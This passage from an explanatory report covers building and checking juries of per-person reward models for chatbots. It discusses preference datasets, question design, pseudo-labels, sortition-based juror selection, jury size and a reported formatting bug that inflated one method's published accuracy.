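All these simulated people were perfectly consistent. Real jurors contradict themselves, so they would probably need to answer more than 10 to 30 questions to reach the same accuracy.

### What real datasets offer

PRISM, the best-known dataset of individual preferences about chatbots, covers many people, but each in little depth. As *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes, participants filled in a survey about themselves and how they wanted AI to behave, then held conversations on topics they chose. They rated responses to their opening message from up to four models on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation continued with the highest-rated model, and they rated two of its responses at each later turn. In total, 1,500 people rated 68,371 responses in 8,011 conversations.

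*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) collected a larger dataset than PRISM, called Community Alignment, with 233,319 choices from 3,603 people in five countries. At each turn of a conversation, participants picked the best of four responses, and they explained 44 percent of their choices. The median participant made 67 choices in 26 conversations, compared with 19 choices in 6 conversations for PRISM.

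Reddit TLDR is the reverse of PRISM, in that a few of its paid workers made thousands of judgements each. For each judgement, a worker compared two summaries of the same Reddit post. Bose and colleagues kept the 40 workers with at least 50 judgements, who averaged about 4,000 each.

The table applies the earlier bound to the average number of judgements per person, using the same made-up variances. The datasets' real variances would differ, and their participants were not randomly sampled from one population, so the table is useful only for rough comparison.

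| Dataset | People | Judgements per person | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 | 18 | 0.009 |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 65 | 0.005 |
| Reddit TLDR | 40 | 4,000 | 0.084 |

Reddit TLDR has about six times as many judgements as PRISM, but its bound is almost ten times as loose. Reddit TLDR is better for estimating one person's weights. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of judgements a person makes, so a Reddit TLDR worker's could be about one-fifteenth the size of a PRISM participant's.

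The number of judgements per person depends on how researchers count. Picking the best of four responses gives three pairs, because the winner beats each of the others. Eldagla and colleagues had a median of 225 pairs per person, or about 75 choices, in a sample of 200 English-speaking Community Alignment participants. Three pairs from one choice carry less information than three separate judgements, since they share a winner and the person's mood at the time. Setting aside test data also reduces the number of judgements left for fitting. When Bose and colleagues reserved half of each PRISM participant's conversations for testing, they had fewer than four examples per person left to fit.

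Collecting more judgements per person does not guarantee a better juror model. Eldagla and colleagues fitted personal terms for 60 new Community Alignment participants, using between 5 and 50 pairs from each. The results never beat the population direction, and with five pairs they were 1.2 percentage points worse. Personal terms didn't help even for the 141 people with at least 200 pairs.

### Why jurors should answer the same questions

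In PRISM, participants wrote their own prompts, so any two people may not have judged the same responses. This makes it hard to tell a difference in preferences from a difference in topics. Suppose one juror asks about contracts and picks long answers, and another asks about houseplants and picks short ones. They may have opposite tastes, or they may both want long answers about contracts and short ones about houseplants.

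Kirk and colleagues point out that training a pooled model on everyone's PRISM data can produce something like personalisation, because people with different preferences tend to ask about different things. The model can respond to the topic without knowing who is asking. If a juror model and a pooled model predict equally well, the juror's preferences may not be distinctive, or the pooled model may have inferred them from the juror's prompts.

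Eldagla and colleagues designed their simulated dataset to avoid a similar problem. If they had generated separate responses for each simulated user, a single model could have learned to recognise which user a response was written for and always scored it higher. They gave every user the same pool, with 20 responses to each of 60 prompts, one high and one low version for each of the ten concepts. Two users chose opposite responses in 37 percent of the distinct pairs, where no single ranking can predict both choices. A shared pool also takes no more work to generate when more people judge it.

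Community Alignment has some of this overlap, because at least ten people answered each of 2,582 prompts. Those answers make up at least 11 percent of the dataset. Participants wrote their own prompts for the rest of the conversations and for every turn after the first. This mixture seems sensible for a jury too, because the organisers need shared questions to compare jurors and the jurors' own questions to learn what matters to them.

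### Why the two responses should differ

A comparison teaches a model little if the responses are nearly the same. Let *d* be the difference between two responses on one feature, and *p* the probability that the juror picks the first. The comparison's *Fisher information* about the juror's weight on that feature, a standard measure of how precisely data determine a number, is

$$p(1-p)\,d^2$$

If the outcome is close to even in both cases, reaching the same precision takes about 100 times as many comparisons with a difference of 0.1 as with a difference of 1. Comparisons with a predictable outcome also add little precision, because *p*(1 − *p*) falls from 0.25 at even odds to about 0.01 when the juror would pick one response 99 percent of the time.

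Ordinary sampling produces many near-duplicate responses. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith and others a secular one, but no dataset can capture this difference if the chatbot only gives secular replies. To see how common the problem is, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people and compared the values they preferred in responses with those that 21 language models expressed. The comparison used two dimensions from the World Values Survey: traditional versus secular values, and survival (economic and physical security) versus self-expression. The models' English responses covered the preferences of only 41 percent of people.

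The researchers got more varied responses by asking one model to write four at once that "represent diverse values", which they call *negatively correlated sampling*. On average, the share of four-response sets that included a traditional response rose from 15 to 60 percent, and the share that included a survival response rose from 30 to 53 percent. Making the sampling more random didn't reliably help, and neither did using many models, because their responses all leaned the same way.

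They then tested whether this made preferences easier to learn. GPT-4o played a person who always favoured one of the four values and labelled three sets of responses to PRISM's prompts. Models fine-tuned on the original PRISM responses, or on ordinary samples from one model, beat the untrained model on that value only slightly more often than chance. Models fine-tuned on the diverse responses won about 70 to 90 percent of the time. This is strong evidence about the effect of the responses, because nothing else changed, but it isn't evidence about real people, because GPT-4o both supplied the labels and scored the results. Community Alignment therefore opens each conversation with three responses generated to be diverse and one ordinary response.

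This method gives a jury's organisers a good deal of influence over which disagreements appear. An instruction to vary values will bring out disagreement about values, but disagreement about tone or length may stay hidden. PRISM told the models to keep their responses under 50 words, so participants who like long answers had little chance to show it.

### Choosing the questions

Organisers can also use *optimal experimental design*, a branch of statistics, to choose questions that are informative as a set. With several features, the information from a set of comparisons is a matrix, the sum of *p*(1 − *p*)*dd*ᵀ over the comparisons, where *d* now lists all the feature differences. A common rule, *D-optimality*, is to pick the set whose matrix has the largest determinant.

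If the organisers have a budget of eight comparisons with roughly even odds, they could vary the two features from earlier, detail and warnings, separately or together.

| Feature differences in the eight pairs | Determinant | Standard error of each weight |
|---|---|---|
| Eight of (1, 1) | 0 | infinite |
| Four of (1, 0), four of (0, 1) | 1 | 1.00 |
| Four of (1, 1), four of (1, −1) | 4 | 0.71 |

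If the more detailed response always has more warnings, no number of comparisons can separate the two preferences. The third design is best because every comparison provides information about both weights. Matching its precision by varying one feature at a time would take 16 comparisons.

The best questions depend on *p*, which depends on the weights that the organisers are trying to find. Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design*, avoid this problem by assuming that each option is equally likely to win, which lets them fix the whole design before anyone answers. They prove that the expected squared error of the fitted weights is at most a constant times the inverse of the information matrix, so a more informative design guarantees a tighter limit on the error. In their tests, which personalised an image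 generator to simulated users, the method needed fewer questions than random selection.

Adaptive methods use the previous answers to choose each new question. Shenfeld and colleagues ask about whichever combination of features is still most uncertain, and report that 10 to 20 questions are enough to determine a user's weights. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) uses just five questions, each about a different criterion.

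A fixed design may still suit a jury better, because every juror can answer the same questions, whereas adaptive questioning reduces this overlap by giving each juror different ones. Adaptive methods also tend to pick close calls, which people answer least consistently. Organisers could compromise by asking everyone the same core questions and using the last ten or so to resolve what is still unclear about each juror.

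Researchers can also choose who answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes a method that uses D-optimality to select conversations and annotators together. This could save money when collecting broad data for the features. It would be a poor way to divide questions among jurors, because a juror whose answers seemed less informative might get too few questions to model them accurately. The review also cautions that such methods often rely on local approximations to the reward model, and that researchers have not fully studied how good these approximations are.

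### Learning from responses that nobody judged

Generating responses takes much less effort than collecting judgements. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is designed to use responses that nobody has judged. The method first trains a juror model on the juror's real comparisons. It then labels other responses as ones the juror would like or dislike, and trains the model on these *pseudo-labels* as well.

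A juror model's scores have no common zero across prompts. Suppose the chosen and rejected responses score 101 and 100 for one prompt, and 1 and 0 for another. The model ranks both pairs correctly, but any single cut-off between liked and disliked responses misclassifies at least one response. Xu and colleagues therefore add a penalty on the square of each pair's average score, which pulls both pairs towards 0.5 and −0.5. For each juror, the method then estimates how likely the juror is to choose a response with a given score. With a threshold of 0.8, it labels responses above 80 percent as liked and those below 20 percent as disliked, and discards the rest. It retrains the model from scratch on the real and guessed labels, and repeats the process.

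The method had the highest average accuracy in every comparison with seven others. For new users, the results were:

| Benchmark | Users | Real labels per new user | PerSPL | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM | simulated | 9 | 95.5% | 94.0% |
| HelpSteer2 | simulated | 10 | 71.2% | 70.9% |
| Reddit TLDR | real | 50 | 70.1% | 69.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | real | 12 | 81.0% | 78.4% |

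The largest gain came from real chatbot users, but that test had only 19 new users. A cleaner test of the pseudo-labels compares results with and without them, leaving everything else unchanged. On HelpSteer2 and Reddit TLDR, they raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1.8 percentage points for users in the training data and by 0 to 0.6 points for new users. Without the penalty that centres the scores, pseudo-labels lowered accuracy for users in the training data by 2.9 to 6.5 points.

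Pseudo-labels help more when the real labels are unreliable. In one test on PersonalLLM, Xu and colleagues reversed a random fifth of the labels, about the error rate implied by the 68 percent self-agreement in the memory study. Adding pseudo-labels then raised accuracy from 81.5 to 84.7 percent. The gain shrank to 0.7 points when all the unjudged responses came from language models absent from the labelled data, so organisers should draw unjudged responses from the system the jury will oversee.

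Collecting 50 real labels from each new user instead of 10 also made little difference on HelpSteer2, raising accuracy only from 65.5 to 66.0 percent. The same increase added about 7 points in Barreto and colleagues' experiment. The HelpSteer2 users differ only in how much weight they put on five qualities, such as helpfulness and correctness, and none of them dislikes any of the five, so there is probably less to learn about each user.

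A pseudo-label is the model's own prediction, so it adds no evidence about what the juror thinks. If a model trained on a dozen answers wrongly predicts that a juror dislikes warnings, it will label hundreds of responses accordingly, and training on those labels will reinforce the mistake. Organisers who use pseudo-labels should keep some of each juror's real answers out of training to check whether the pseudo-labels have made the model better or worse at predicting that juror's answers.

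## Which people the jury represents

A jury can represent the wrong people even when every juror has given plenty of answers. Fewer people give feedback on an AI system than are affected by it, and only some of them give enough for a juror model. Organisers usually want the jury to represent everyone the system affects, but they can seat only the people they can model.

### How the pool shrinks

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited English speakers through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Outside the UK and the US, they ran a separate study in each of 33 countries so that the website's most active countries wouldn't dominate. The participants were born in 75 countries, but the sample was still disproportionately White, Western and educated. About 84 percent had already used a language model, either directly or inside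 another product. PRISM therefore contains fewer opinions from people who avoid chatbots, even though chatbots affect them too, for instance when an employer uses one to sort job applications.

For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues tried to match the people who use generative AI in each of five countries, rather than the whole population, but even this was difficult. The recruitment company screened everyone for English because the instructions were in English, including people who would judge responses in French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi. Many people over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call, and their work was often late or incomplete. In India, 69 percent of the participants were men. The researchers also removed more than 350 people who had failed several quality checks.

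Some people sign up but never provide usable ratings. All 1,500 PRISM participants filled in the survey, but *PEBS* (2026), a paper on adjusting reward models to individual raters, counts only 1,396 with usable ratings. Researchers then drop anyone who supplied too little data to fit or test a juror model. Bose and colleagues required six conversations from each PRISM participant, which left 1,286. For Reddit TLDR, they learned the shared features from only 20 of the 40 workers who met their 50-judgement minimum, so those 20 workers' preferences determined which differences between people the models could represent. Eldagla and colleagues kept English-language participants in Community Alignment who had at least 50 usable pairs, then cut the sample to 200 to limit the computing required.

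People who drop out may think differently from those who stay, so dropout can change the mix of views in the pool as well as its size. Suppose 20 percent of recruits dislike chatty answers. If half of them quit because the chatbots annoy them, and only 10 percent of everyone else quits, the group's share of the pool falls from 20 to about 12 percent.

Keeping people who gave few answers doesn't fully solve the problem. A method that starts from the population's weights would leave their models close to the majority's view, so their seats wouldn't really represent them. Where possible, organisers should collect more answers from these people.

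### Choosing jurors by lottery

Citizens' assemblies also start from an unrepresentative pool, because some kinds of people are more likely to volunteer. A plain lottery would reproduce the imbalance. *Sortition* with quotas sets how many panel members must come from each group, such as each age band, and selects members at random within those quotas.

When there are several quotas, the organisers also need a fair way to choose among the panels that meet them. LEXIMIN, an algorithm that Flanigan and colleagues published in 2021, gives each acceptable panel a probability of being chosen. It sets these probabilities to make the lowest chance of selection for any volunteer as high as possible, then the next lowest, and so on.

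Suppose a panel of two must have one man and one woman, and one younger and one older person. The volunteers are three younger men, two older women, one older man and one younger woman. Six acceptable panels pair a younger man with an older woman, and only one pairs the older man with the younger woman. If the organisers drew one of these seven panels at random, the older man and the younger woman would each have a 14 percent chance of selection. Under LEXIMIN, they and the younger men each have a 25 percent chance, and each older woman has a 37.5 percent chance.

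### Training on a panel

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, applied this lottery to PRISM. They trained chatbots on people's comparisons using *direct preference optimisation*, which needs no separate reward model, so they didn't build juror models. The experiment therefore tests who should supply the feedback, but organisers could use the same lottery to select a jury of models.

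The pool contained 1,394 people and 57,750 comparisons. Sana and colleagues set quotas to match US adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. Each group's share of the panel had to be within a tenth of its share of the population, so a group that made up 20 percent of adults had to fill 18 to 22 percent of the seats. The largest panel that met all the quotas had 145 people, about one in ten of the pool.

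The researchers used the lottery in two ways. *Hard Panel* draws one panel and trains only on its members' comparisons. *Soft Panel* trains on everyone's comparisons and weights each person by their chance of selection. Let *L*_i be the average training penalty on person *i*'s comparisons, π_i that person's chance of selection, *k* the panel size and *S* the panel drawn. The two methods minimise

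$$\text{Hard: } \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in S} L_i \qquad\qquad \text{Soft: } \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i} \pi_i L_i$$

Person *i* is on the panel in a fraction π_i of all draws, so averaging the Hard Panel formula over all possible draws gives exactly the Soft Panel formula. In the example with seven volunteers, Soft Panel would give each older woman's comparisons 1.5 times the weight of anyone else's. Both methods average within each person first, so nobody gains influence by making more comparisons.

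Sana and colleagues trained Llama models with about 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and tested them against a 75-clause constitution for AI systems. The constitution came from an earlier project in which about 1,000 US adults, chosen to be broadly representative, proposed rules and voted on them. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each clause, then ranked the answers of five versions of each model five times per question, which gave 15,000 rankings. The table shows the results for the largest model, where an answer earns 4 points for first place and 0 for last.

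| Training data | People | Comparisons | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's own US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2.01 |
| All of PRISM, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 |
| None | – | – | 1.49 |

Hard Panel's answers won 61.8 percent of comparisons with answers from the model trained on all of PRISM, and Soft Panel's won 52.0 percent. The methods ranked in the same order at all three model sizes, and Soft Panel's lead over unweighted training grew from 0.04 points in the smallest model to 0.08 in the largest.

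Hard Panel did much better than Soft Panel, which is odd because Soft Panel's objective is the average over all the Hard Panels that the lottery could have drawn. One explanation is luck, since the researchers drew only one panel for the main comparison. Their confidence intervals cover variation in the rankings but not in who the lottery picked.

Repetition is another possible explanation. Every model received the same number of training updates, which amounted to two passes through the full dataset but about 20 through Hard Panel's and 12 through the US sample's. Among these three, more repetition went with a higher score. Sana and colleagues partly addressed this by shortening training for the two small datasets until the parameters had changed about as much as in the other models. The order held, and Hard Panel's lead over the US sample narrowed from 0.34 to 0.32 points. But the shortened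 run still went through Hard Panel's data about 12 times. A model trained on data from 145 people drawn without quotas would show how much of the advantage comes from representativeness, but none of the five versions was trained that way.

Soft Panel's small lead over unweighted training is also hard to interpret. Unweighted training counts every comparison equally, so people who rated more comparisons have more influence. Some or all of the lead could come from giving each person equal weight before applying the demographic weights.

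The later conference version, *Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, adds a second dataset and finds that the better method depends on the data. Hard Panel still gave the best result on PRISM, but Soft Panel was more competitive where selecting a panel meant discarding much higher-quality comparisons. This makes sense because a panel that excludes nine-tenths of the pool has to make up for the lost information.

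A jury of separate models can avoid much of this trade-off. The organisers can learn the shared features from everyone's comparisons and use the lottery only to decide who votes. Juror models also take little compute to run, so everyone with a model could vote, with each vote weighted by π_i.

### What quotas leave unbalanced

Sana and colleagues' panel met every quota for US adults, but PRISM lists only 56 of the panel's 145 members under the US, and 27 under the UK. The researchers chose from the whole pool because it had too few Americans to fill the quotas. A British graduate can therefore fill a seat meant for an American graduate, but may not share American views on guns or healthcare.

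The quotas also apply to one attribute at a time. A panel of 100 could meet quotas of half women and half over 50 even if all the women were over 50 and all the men were younger. Quotas on combinations of attributes would prevent this, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Two genders, four age bands and five levels of education make 40, some of which might have no volunteers.

Balancing a sample on some attributes can leave others as skewed as before. Zhang and colleagues used the same selection algorithm to find subsets of Community Alignment balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. In the US, this reduced the sample from 672 people to 350.

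| US participants | Full sample | Balanced subset |
|---|---|---|
| At least some graduate study | 41.7% | 41.4% |
| Secondary education or less | 8.2% | 9.4% |
| Left-leaning | 32.8% | 33.7% |
| Right-leaning | 16.8% | 14.5% |

The mix of education levels barely changed, and people on the left outnumbered people on the right by slightly more than before. Zhang and colleagues had also hoped to balance education but found it the hardest attribute to match. They warn against treating the subsets as fully representative.

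Adding a quota for politics would correct the political imbalance but make the panel smaller. Quotas cannot correct for differences between volunteers and non-volunteers in the same group, such as volunteers' greater interest in AI. Demographic attributes also predict individual preferences only weakly, so a panel could match the population on all seven of Sana and colleagues' attributes and still want different things from a chatbot than the population does.

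### How many jurors are enough

Even a perfectly fair lottery produces unrepresentative juries by chance. If a share *p* of the population prefers one response and the organisers draw *n* jurors at random, the standard error of the jury's vote share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 30 jurors and an even split, the standard error of the jury's vote share is about 9 percentage points. The table also shows how often a jury's majority would differ from the population's if the population split 55 to 45.

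| Jurors | Standard error near 50% | Wrong majority |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.1 points | 23% |
| 100 | 5.0 points | 13% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | less than 0.1% |

A jury of 30 would also tie about 12 percent of the time. Quotas reduce these errors only to the extent that the attributes predict how people vote, and those attributes probably predict votes on chatbot responses poorly.

Kirk and colleagues used real ratings to test the effect of panel size. For random groups of 10, 20, 50 or 100 participants, they found the chatbot each group rated highest on average and checked how the wider population had rated it. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a chatbot that other people liked less. Groups of 100 American men chose worse for the US sample as a whole than representative groups of the same size. Groups of 100 White participants appeared to choose better for the US sample than representative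 groups did, but worse for participants who weren't White. A more uniform group may find the majority's favourite more reliably. Organisers who judge a jury by average satisfaction could therefore prefer one that leaves out minorities.

The number of jurors needed also depends on how much people disagree. Freedman gave each simulated juror values imagined to be typical of the 16th, 20th or 21st century, then drew 200 juries of 30 from each population and had them vote on ten answers to a question about gender equality. When the answer with the most first-place votes won, practically every 16th-century jury picked the same one. Among juries drawn evenly from the three centuries, the most frequent winner won only 55 percent of the time. A different 30 people from the same mixed population could easily have picked a different answer.

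Organisers may want a jury whose whole mixture of preferences matches the population's, because it would be a good substitute for the population on questions that nobody has thought of yet. Such a jury needs far more people than one used only to estimate the vote share on a single question. With six reward features, a juror's ballot depends only on the direction of their weights in six-dimensional space, and the possible directions form a five-dimensional surface. Halving the typical distance between a member of the population and the nearest juror takes about twice as many jurors along each of the five dimensions, or 2⁵ = 32 times as many in total. A jury of 30 would have to grow to about 960 to halve that distance, whereas 120 jurors would be enough to halve the error in a single vote share.

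Freedman cites a theorem that gives nearly the same rate for the *Wasserstein distance* between the jury and the population. This distance is the smallest average amount people's directions would have to move to turn one mixture into the other. The factor of 32 is pessimistic because real preferences may fall into a few clusters or vary mostly along one or two dimensions, in which case a smaller jury could match them well.

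### Replacing jurors as values change

A jury that matches the population today can become outdated. Freedman's remedy is a *sliding-window jury*. In each period, the organisers recruit *N* new people, fit their weights on the existing features and add their models to the jury. They also remove every model that has served for ω periods, the length of the window. With 30 recruits per period and a window of five periods, the jury settles at 150 models.

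Freedman proves a limit on the Wasserstein distance between this jury and the current population:

$$\text{distance} \;\le\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{\omega N}\sum_{j} \lVert \hat u_j - u_j \rVert}_{\text{estimation}} \;+\; \underbrace{W_1(\text{jurors},\, \text{window})}_{\text{sampling}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{(\omega - 1)\,\delta}{2}}_{\text{staleness}}$$

The estimation term is the average gap between each juror's true direction, *u*_j, and the direction the model learned, *û*_j. The sampling term is the Wasserstein distance, *W*₁, between the jurors' true directions and those of the whole population, averaged over the periods in the window. The staleness term limits how far this averaged population can be from the current one if the population moves by at most δ per period. The proof uses the triangle inequality, by which the direct distance between two points can't be longer than a route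 through other points.

To derive the staleness term, suppose δ is 0.02 and the window is five periods. The newest jurors come from the current population, so their difference from it is zero. Jurors recruited one, two, three and four periods ago come from populations that differ from the current one by at most 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08. The average of these five numbers is 0.04.

A longer window increases staleness, but it also makes the jury larger, which reduces sampling error. For illustration, the table uses 30 recruits per period, a sampling term of 0.5 for a jury of 30, and the slow rate of improvement for six features.

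| Window | Jurors | Sampling | Staleness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 150 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| 7 | 210 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 600 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.46 |

The sum is lowest with a window of seven, though five is almost as good. If values changed ten times as fast, the organisers would do best to replace the whole jury every period. The table omits the estimation term because it is an average over jurors, so there is no reason to expect a longer window to lower it.

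The organisers wouldn't know δ, and 30 recruits per period would be too few to measure a drift of 0.02 reliably. Even if nobody's views had changed, the difference between two successive groups' vote shares on the same question would have a standard error of 13 percentage points. The organisers would need a larger survey, or many periods of data, to choose the window well.

The bound also measures only preferences that the existing features can express. If a new concern arises that no feature tracks, even newly recruited jurors' models could omit it while the calculated distance stays small.

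Freedman also assumes that each period's recruits are a random sample of the population, which neither PRISM nor Community Alignment achieved. Adding a fourth term to the same triangle inequality would account for biased recruitment. This term would be the distance between the people the organisers can recruit and the people the system affects. Recruiting more jurors from the same source, or replacing them more often, would not reduce this distance.

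## Whether the models predict the individuals they stand for

High accuracy alone doesn't show that a juror model has learned anything specific to its juror, because a single reward model trained on everyone's feedback may predict that juror just as accurately. If 30 juror models had learned only the population's overall preferences, they would all produce the same vote.

### What a juror model has to beat

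A fair test uses comparisons by the juror that were left out of training. The juror's model should predict them better than another juror's model does, and better than the population direction does, because otherwise one model could serve everybody. Suppose Ana's model correctly predicts 64 percent of her choices, the population direction 67 percent and Ben's model 58 percent. Ana's model does better than Ben's, so it contains something specific to her, but it is too noisy to be worth using instead of the population direction. If all three scored 67 percent, her model would contain nothing specific to her.

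Swapping models is most informative on questions that both jurors answered, because otherwise a difference in topics could look like a difference in tastes.

The juror's own consistency limits how well any model can do. The 68 percent self-agreement in the memory study would allow a perfect model to reach 80 percent if people were equally unsure about every pair. But the same 68 percent could come from people who were certain about 36 percent of the pairs and tossed a coin for the rest, and then a perfect model would reach only 68 percent. In general, if a share *a* of repeated answers agree and the juror hasn't changed their mind, the ceiling lies between

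$$a \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}$$

A model that uses the same weights for everyone can leave little room for personal weights to improve predictions. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* also reports such a model. A language model scores each pair of responses on about a dozen features, such as how relevant the remembered facts are, and the weights are learned from other people's choices. The weighted model predicted 72.8 percent of the clear preferences of people absent from its training data, compared with 59.6 percent for a language model asked directly which response the person would prefer. People agreed with themselves on 73.9 percent of clear preferences, which puts the ceiling on accuracy between 74 and 85 percent. The features used facts about each person but none of the person's past choices. Good features can apparently capture some of the differences between people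 that personal weights are meant to capture.

### LoRe's results and a formatting error

LoRe, the method with non-negative juror weights, produced the best-known positive result on real chatbot users. Bose and colleagues learned the reward features from half of the people in each dataset and fitted only the weights for the other half. The table shows accuracy for these new people, averaged over 20 random splits.

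| Dataset | Answers per new person | Untuned reward model | Pooled reward model | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM (simulated, very diverse) | 9 | 76.1% | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| Reddit TLDR | 50 | 57.3% | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| PRISM | about 4 | 57.3% | 61.0% | 71.0% |

LoRe's largest gain, 10 percentage points, came from the dataset with the fewest answers per person. This is surprising because, in Barreto and colleagues' simulations, personal models fitted to three or five answers did worse than a pooled model, even though the simulated people never contradicted themselves.

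In November 2026, Eldagla and colleagues reported a fault in the code that Bose and colleagues had released. The code stored each chosen response as plain text and each rejected response as a list. Rejected responses kept the list's punctuation when the code prepared the text for the reward model, so a rejected answer appeared as ['Paris is lovely in May.'] and a chosen one appeared without the brackets and quotation marks. A model could identify the chosen response by its lack of brackets, even in the test data, which had the same fault.

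The released code gave a held-out accuracy of about 98 percent. After Eldagla and colleagues formatted both responses identically, accuracy fell to about 59 percent, the same as the untuned reward model. They also discarded 151 comparisons that had no rejected response, and corrected a second fault. LoRe can pull its features towards the direction that the pretrained reward model uses for scoring, but the code had loaded a column of numbers from an unrelated layer instead of that direction.

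An accuracy of 98 percent should have raised suspicion, because people don't agree with themselves that often on ordinary pairs of responses. Another sign of the problem was that all of LoRe's features had converged on a single direction, which detected the brackets.

LoRe's published accuracy was 71 percent, not 98. Eldagla and colleagues cite private correspondence with the LoRe team indicating that the fault affected the published accuracies. But the fault doesn't obviously explain LoRe's lead over the pooled model, because a pooled model trained on the same text could have detected the brackets just as easily, and its published accuracy was 61 percent. The 10-point gap is therefore unexplained and is no longer good evidence that LoRe predicts individuals. Eldagla and colleagues did not retest the Reddit TLDR result, where LoRe's lead was already sensitive to the amount of data. That lead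 was 6.2 points when each worker in the training half supplied 100 comparisons and 2.4 points when each supplied 150.

On corrected data from Community Alignment, LoRe memorised its training comparisons, predicting 99.5 percent of them but only 61 percent of new ones, about 3 points below the untuned reward model. Eldagla and colleagues' own method, Reward Basis Decomposition, predicted only 72.5 percent of its training comparisons but 67 percent of new ones. They attribute the difference to their stronger penalties on large weights. With a single feature, which leaves little room to memorise, LoRe was only 0.4 points below the untuned model.

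### What the personal terms added

Setting the personal terms to zero let Eldagla and colleagues test whether the improvement came from those terms or from the population direction. They reserved a fifth of the conversation turns from their 200 Community Alignment participants for tuning and another fifth for testing. Holding out whole turns keeps the three pairs from one choice together. If one of those pairs were in the training data and another in the test data, a model could score well by memorizing the winner.

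Adding the personal terms changed accuracy by −0.0007 ± 0.0019, a drop of less than a tenth of a percentage point, or about six predictions on roughly 9,000 test pairs. The margin is the standard deviation across random starts and different numbers of features, so it does not include variation from which 200 people were sampled. The whole 3-point gain over the untuned reward model came from the population direction.

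A heavy penalty on the personal terms could have suppressed real differences, so the researchers repeated the test with nine penalty strengths between 0 and 16. The personal terms never helped. With no penalty, their contribution was −0.0012 ± 0.0024, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because training must have stopped well short of the best fit. If training penalises the population weights and not the personal terms, the best fit moves everything into the personal terms, so removing them should have ruined the predictions. It barely changed them. More convincing evidence that the personal terms don't help is that the penalty selected in tuning was 10, the strongest option available there, although the options differed by only about 0.1 points.

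More data per person didn't help either, even for the 37 people with at least 250 pairs. The table gives the full adaptation results for the 60 new participants. The researchers learned the features and the population direction from the other 140 participants, then fitted a personal term for each of the 60.

| Pairs from each new person | Population direction | With personal term | Difference (points) |
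|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

The untuned reward model scored 63.8 percent on these people, so the population direction worked about as well for newcomers as for the people it was fitted to. The researchers also split 941 participants into halves and fitted a population direction to each. The first half's direction predicted the second half's choices with 67.0 percent accuracy, compared with 67.2 percent for the direction fitted to the second half.

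The result was the same on PRISM, with 15,754 test pairs from 1,029 people. In one split, the population direction predicted 63.3 percent of choices and the untuned reward model predicted 59.0 percent, but adding the personal terms did not reliably improve the predictions. On both datasets, a person's own direction predicted their choices no better than that of another person chosen at random.

### Could the method have found personal preferences?

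Eldagla and colleagues tested their method on simulated users with planted preferences, because a method that never detects personal preferences would give the same result whether or not people had any. The 60 users judged the same responses but often disagreed. Averaged over four runs, a user's own direction predicted their judgments 40 points more accurately than another user's direction did.

The second control used real response pairs from PRISM. The researchers took the embedding difference for each pair, removed any existing preference along one chosen direction, and added an artificial one. Half the imaginary people liked this direction and half disliked it. With 15 pairs per person, the method predicted 83 percent of choices, compared with 54 percent without the added preference. In a direct comparison, personal directions reached 88 percent and a single global direction reached 57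 percent. The results were almost the same whether the added direction was random or represented confidence or fluency.

This rules out the simplest explanation for the null result, that PRISM has too few answers per person for the method to find anything. But the planted preference was very strong, at half the typical length of an embedding difference. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, only about 1/64 of a difference's length normally lies along a random direction, so the planted preference was about 32 times as large as the component that would naturally be there. It also divided people into just two opposing camps. The researchers tried one stronger setting and none between this one and zero, so the weakest preference the method could detect is unknown.

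Eldagla and colleagues say that their result concerns what the method can recover with one representation, one type of model and the available data. It does not show that people lack individual preferences. All the features came from a single frozen reward model trained to score responses for everyone, which may have discarded the details that people disagree about. In Barreto and colleagues' simulations, small networks on top of a frozen language model did much worse than the full method, which also trained the language model.

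A weighted sum can also miss preferences that vary by topic. Nobody has measured how often Community Alignment participants would repeat their own choices. If that rate is close to the 68 percent in the memory study, a population direction with 67 percent accuracy may already be near the highest possible, and even a perfect personal model could improve on it only slightly.

### Asking the same people two years later

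A person's opinion of a finished system is a more direct test than old comparisons. For *PRISM-X*, published in May 2026, Kirk and colleagues invited PRISM participants back two years after they had given their ratings, and 530 people from 52 countries took part. They compared four chatbots without knowing which was which:

- an ordinary Llama model with 8 billion parameters
- the same model, tuned on the pooled PRISM preferences
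- the same model, tuned on the PRISM preferences with a personal component for each participant
- an untuned Llama model whose instructions described the participant

The personal component is a set of ten learned vectors placed before the participant's prompt. Each set is a weighted mixture of shared components, so the design resembles a reward model with shared features and separate weights for each juror.

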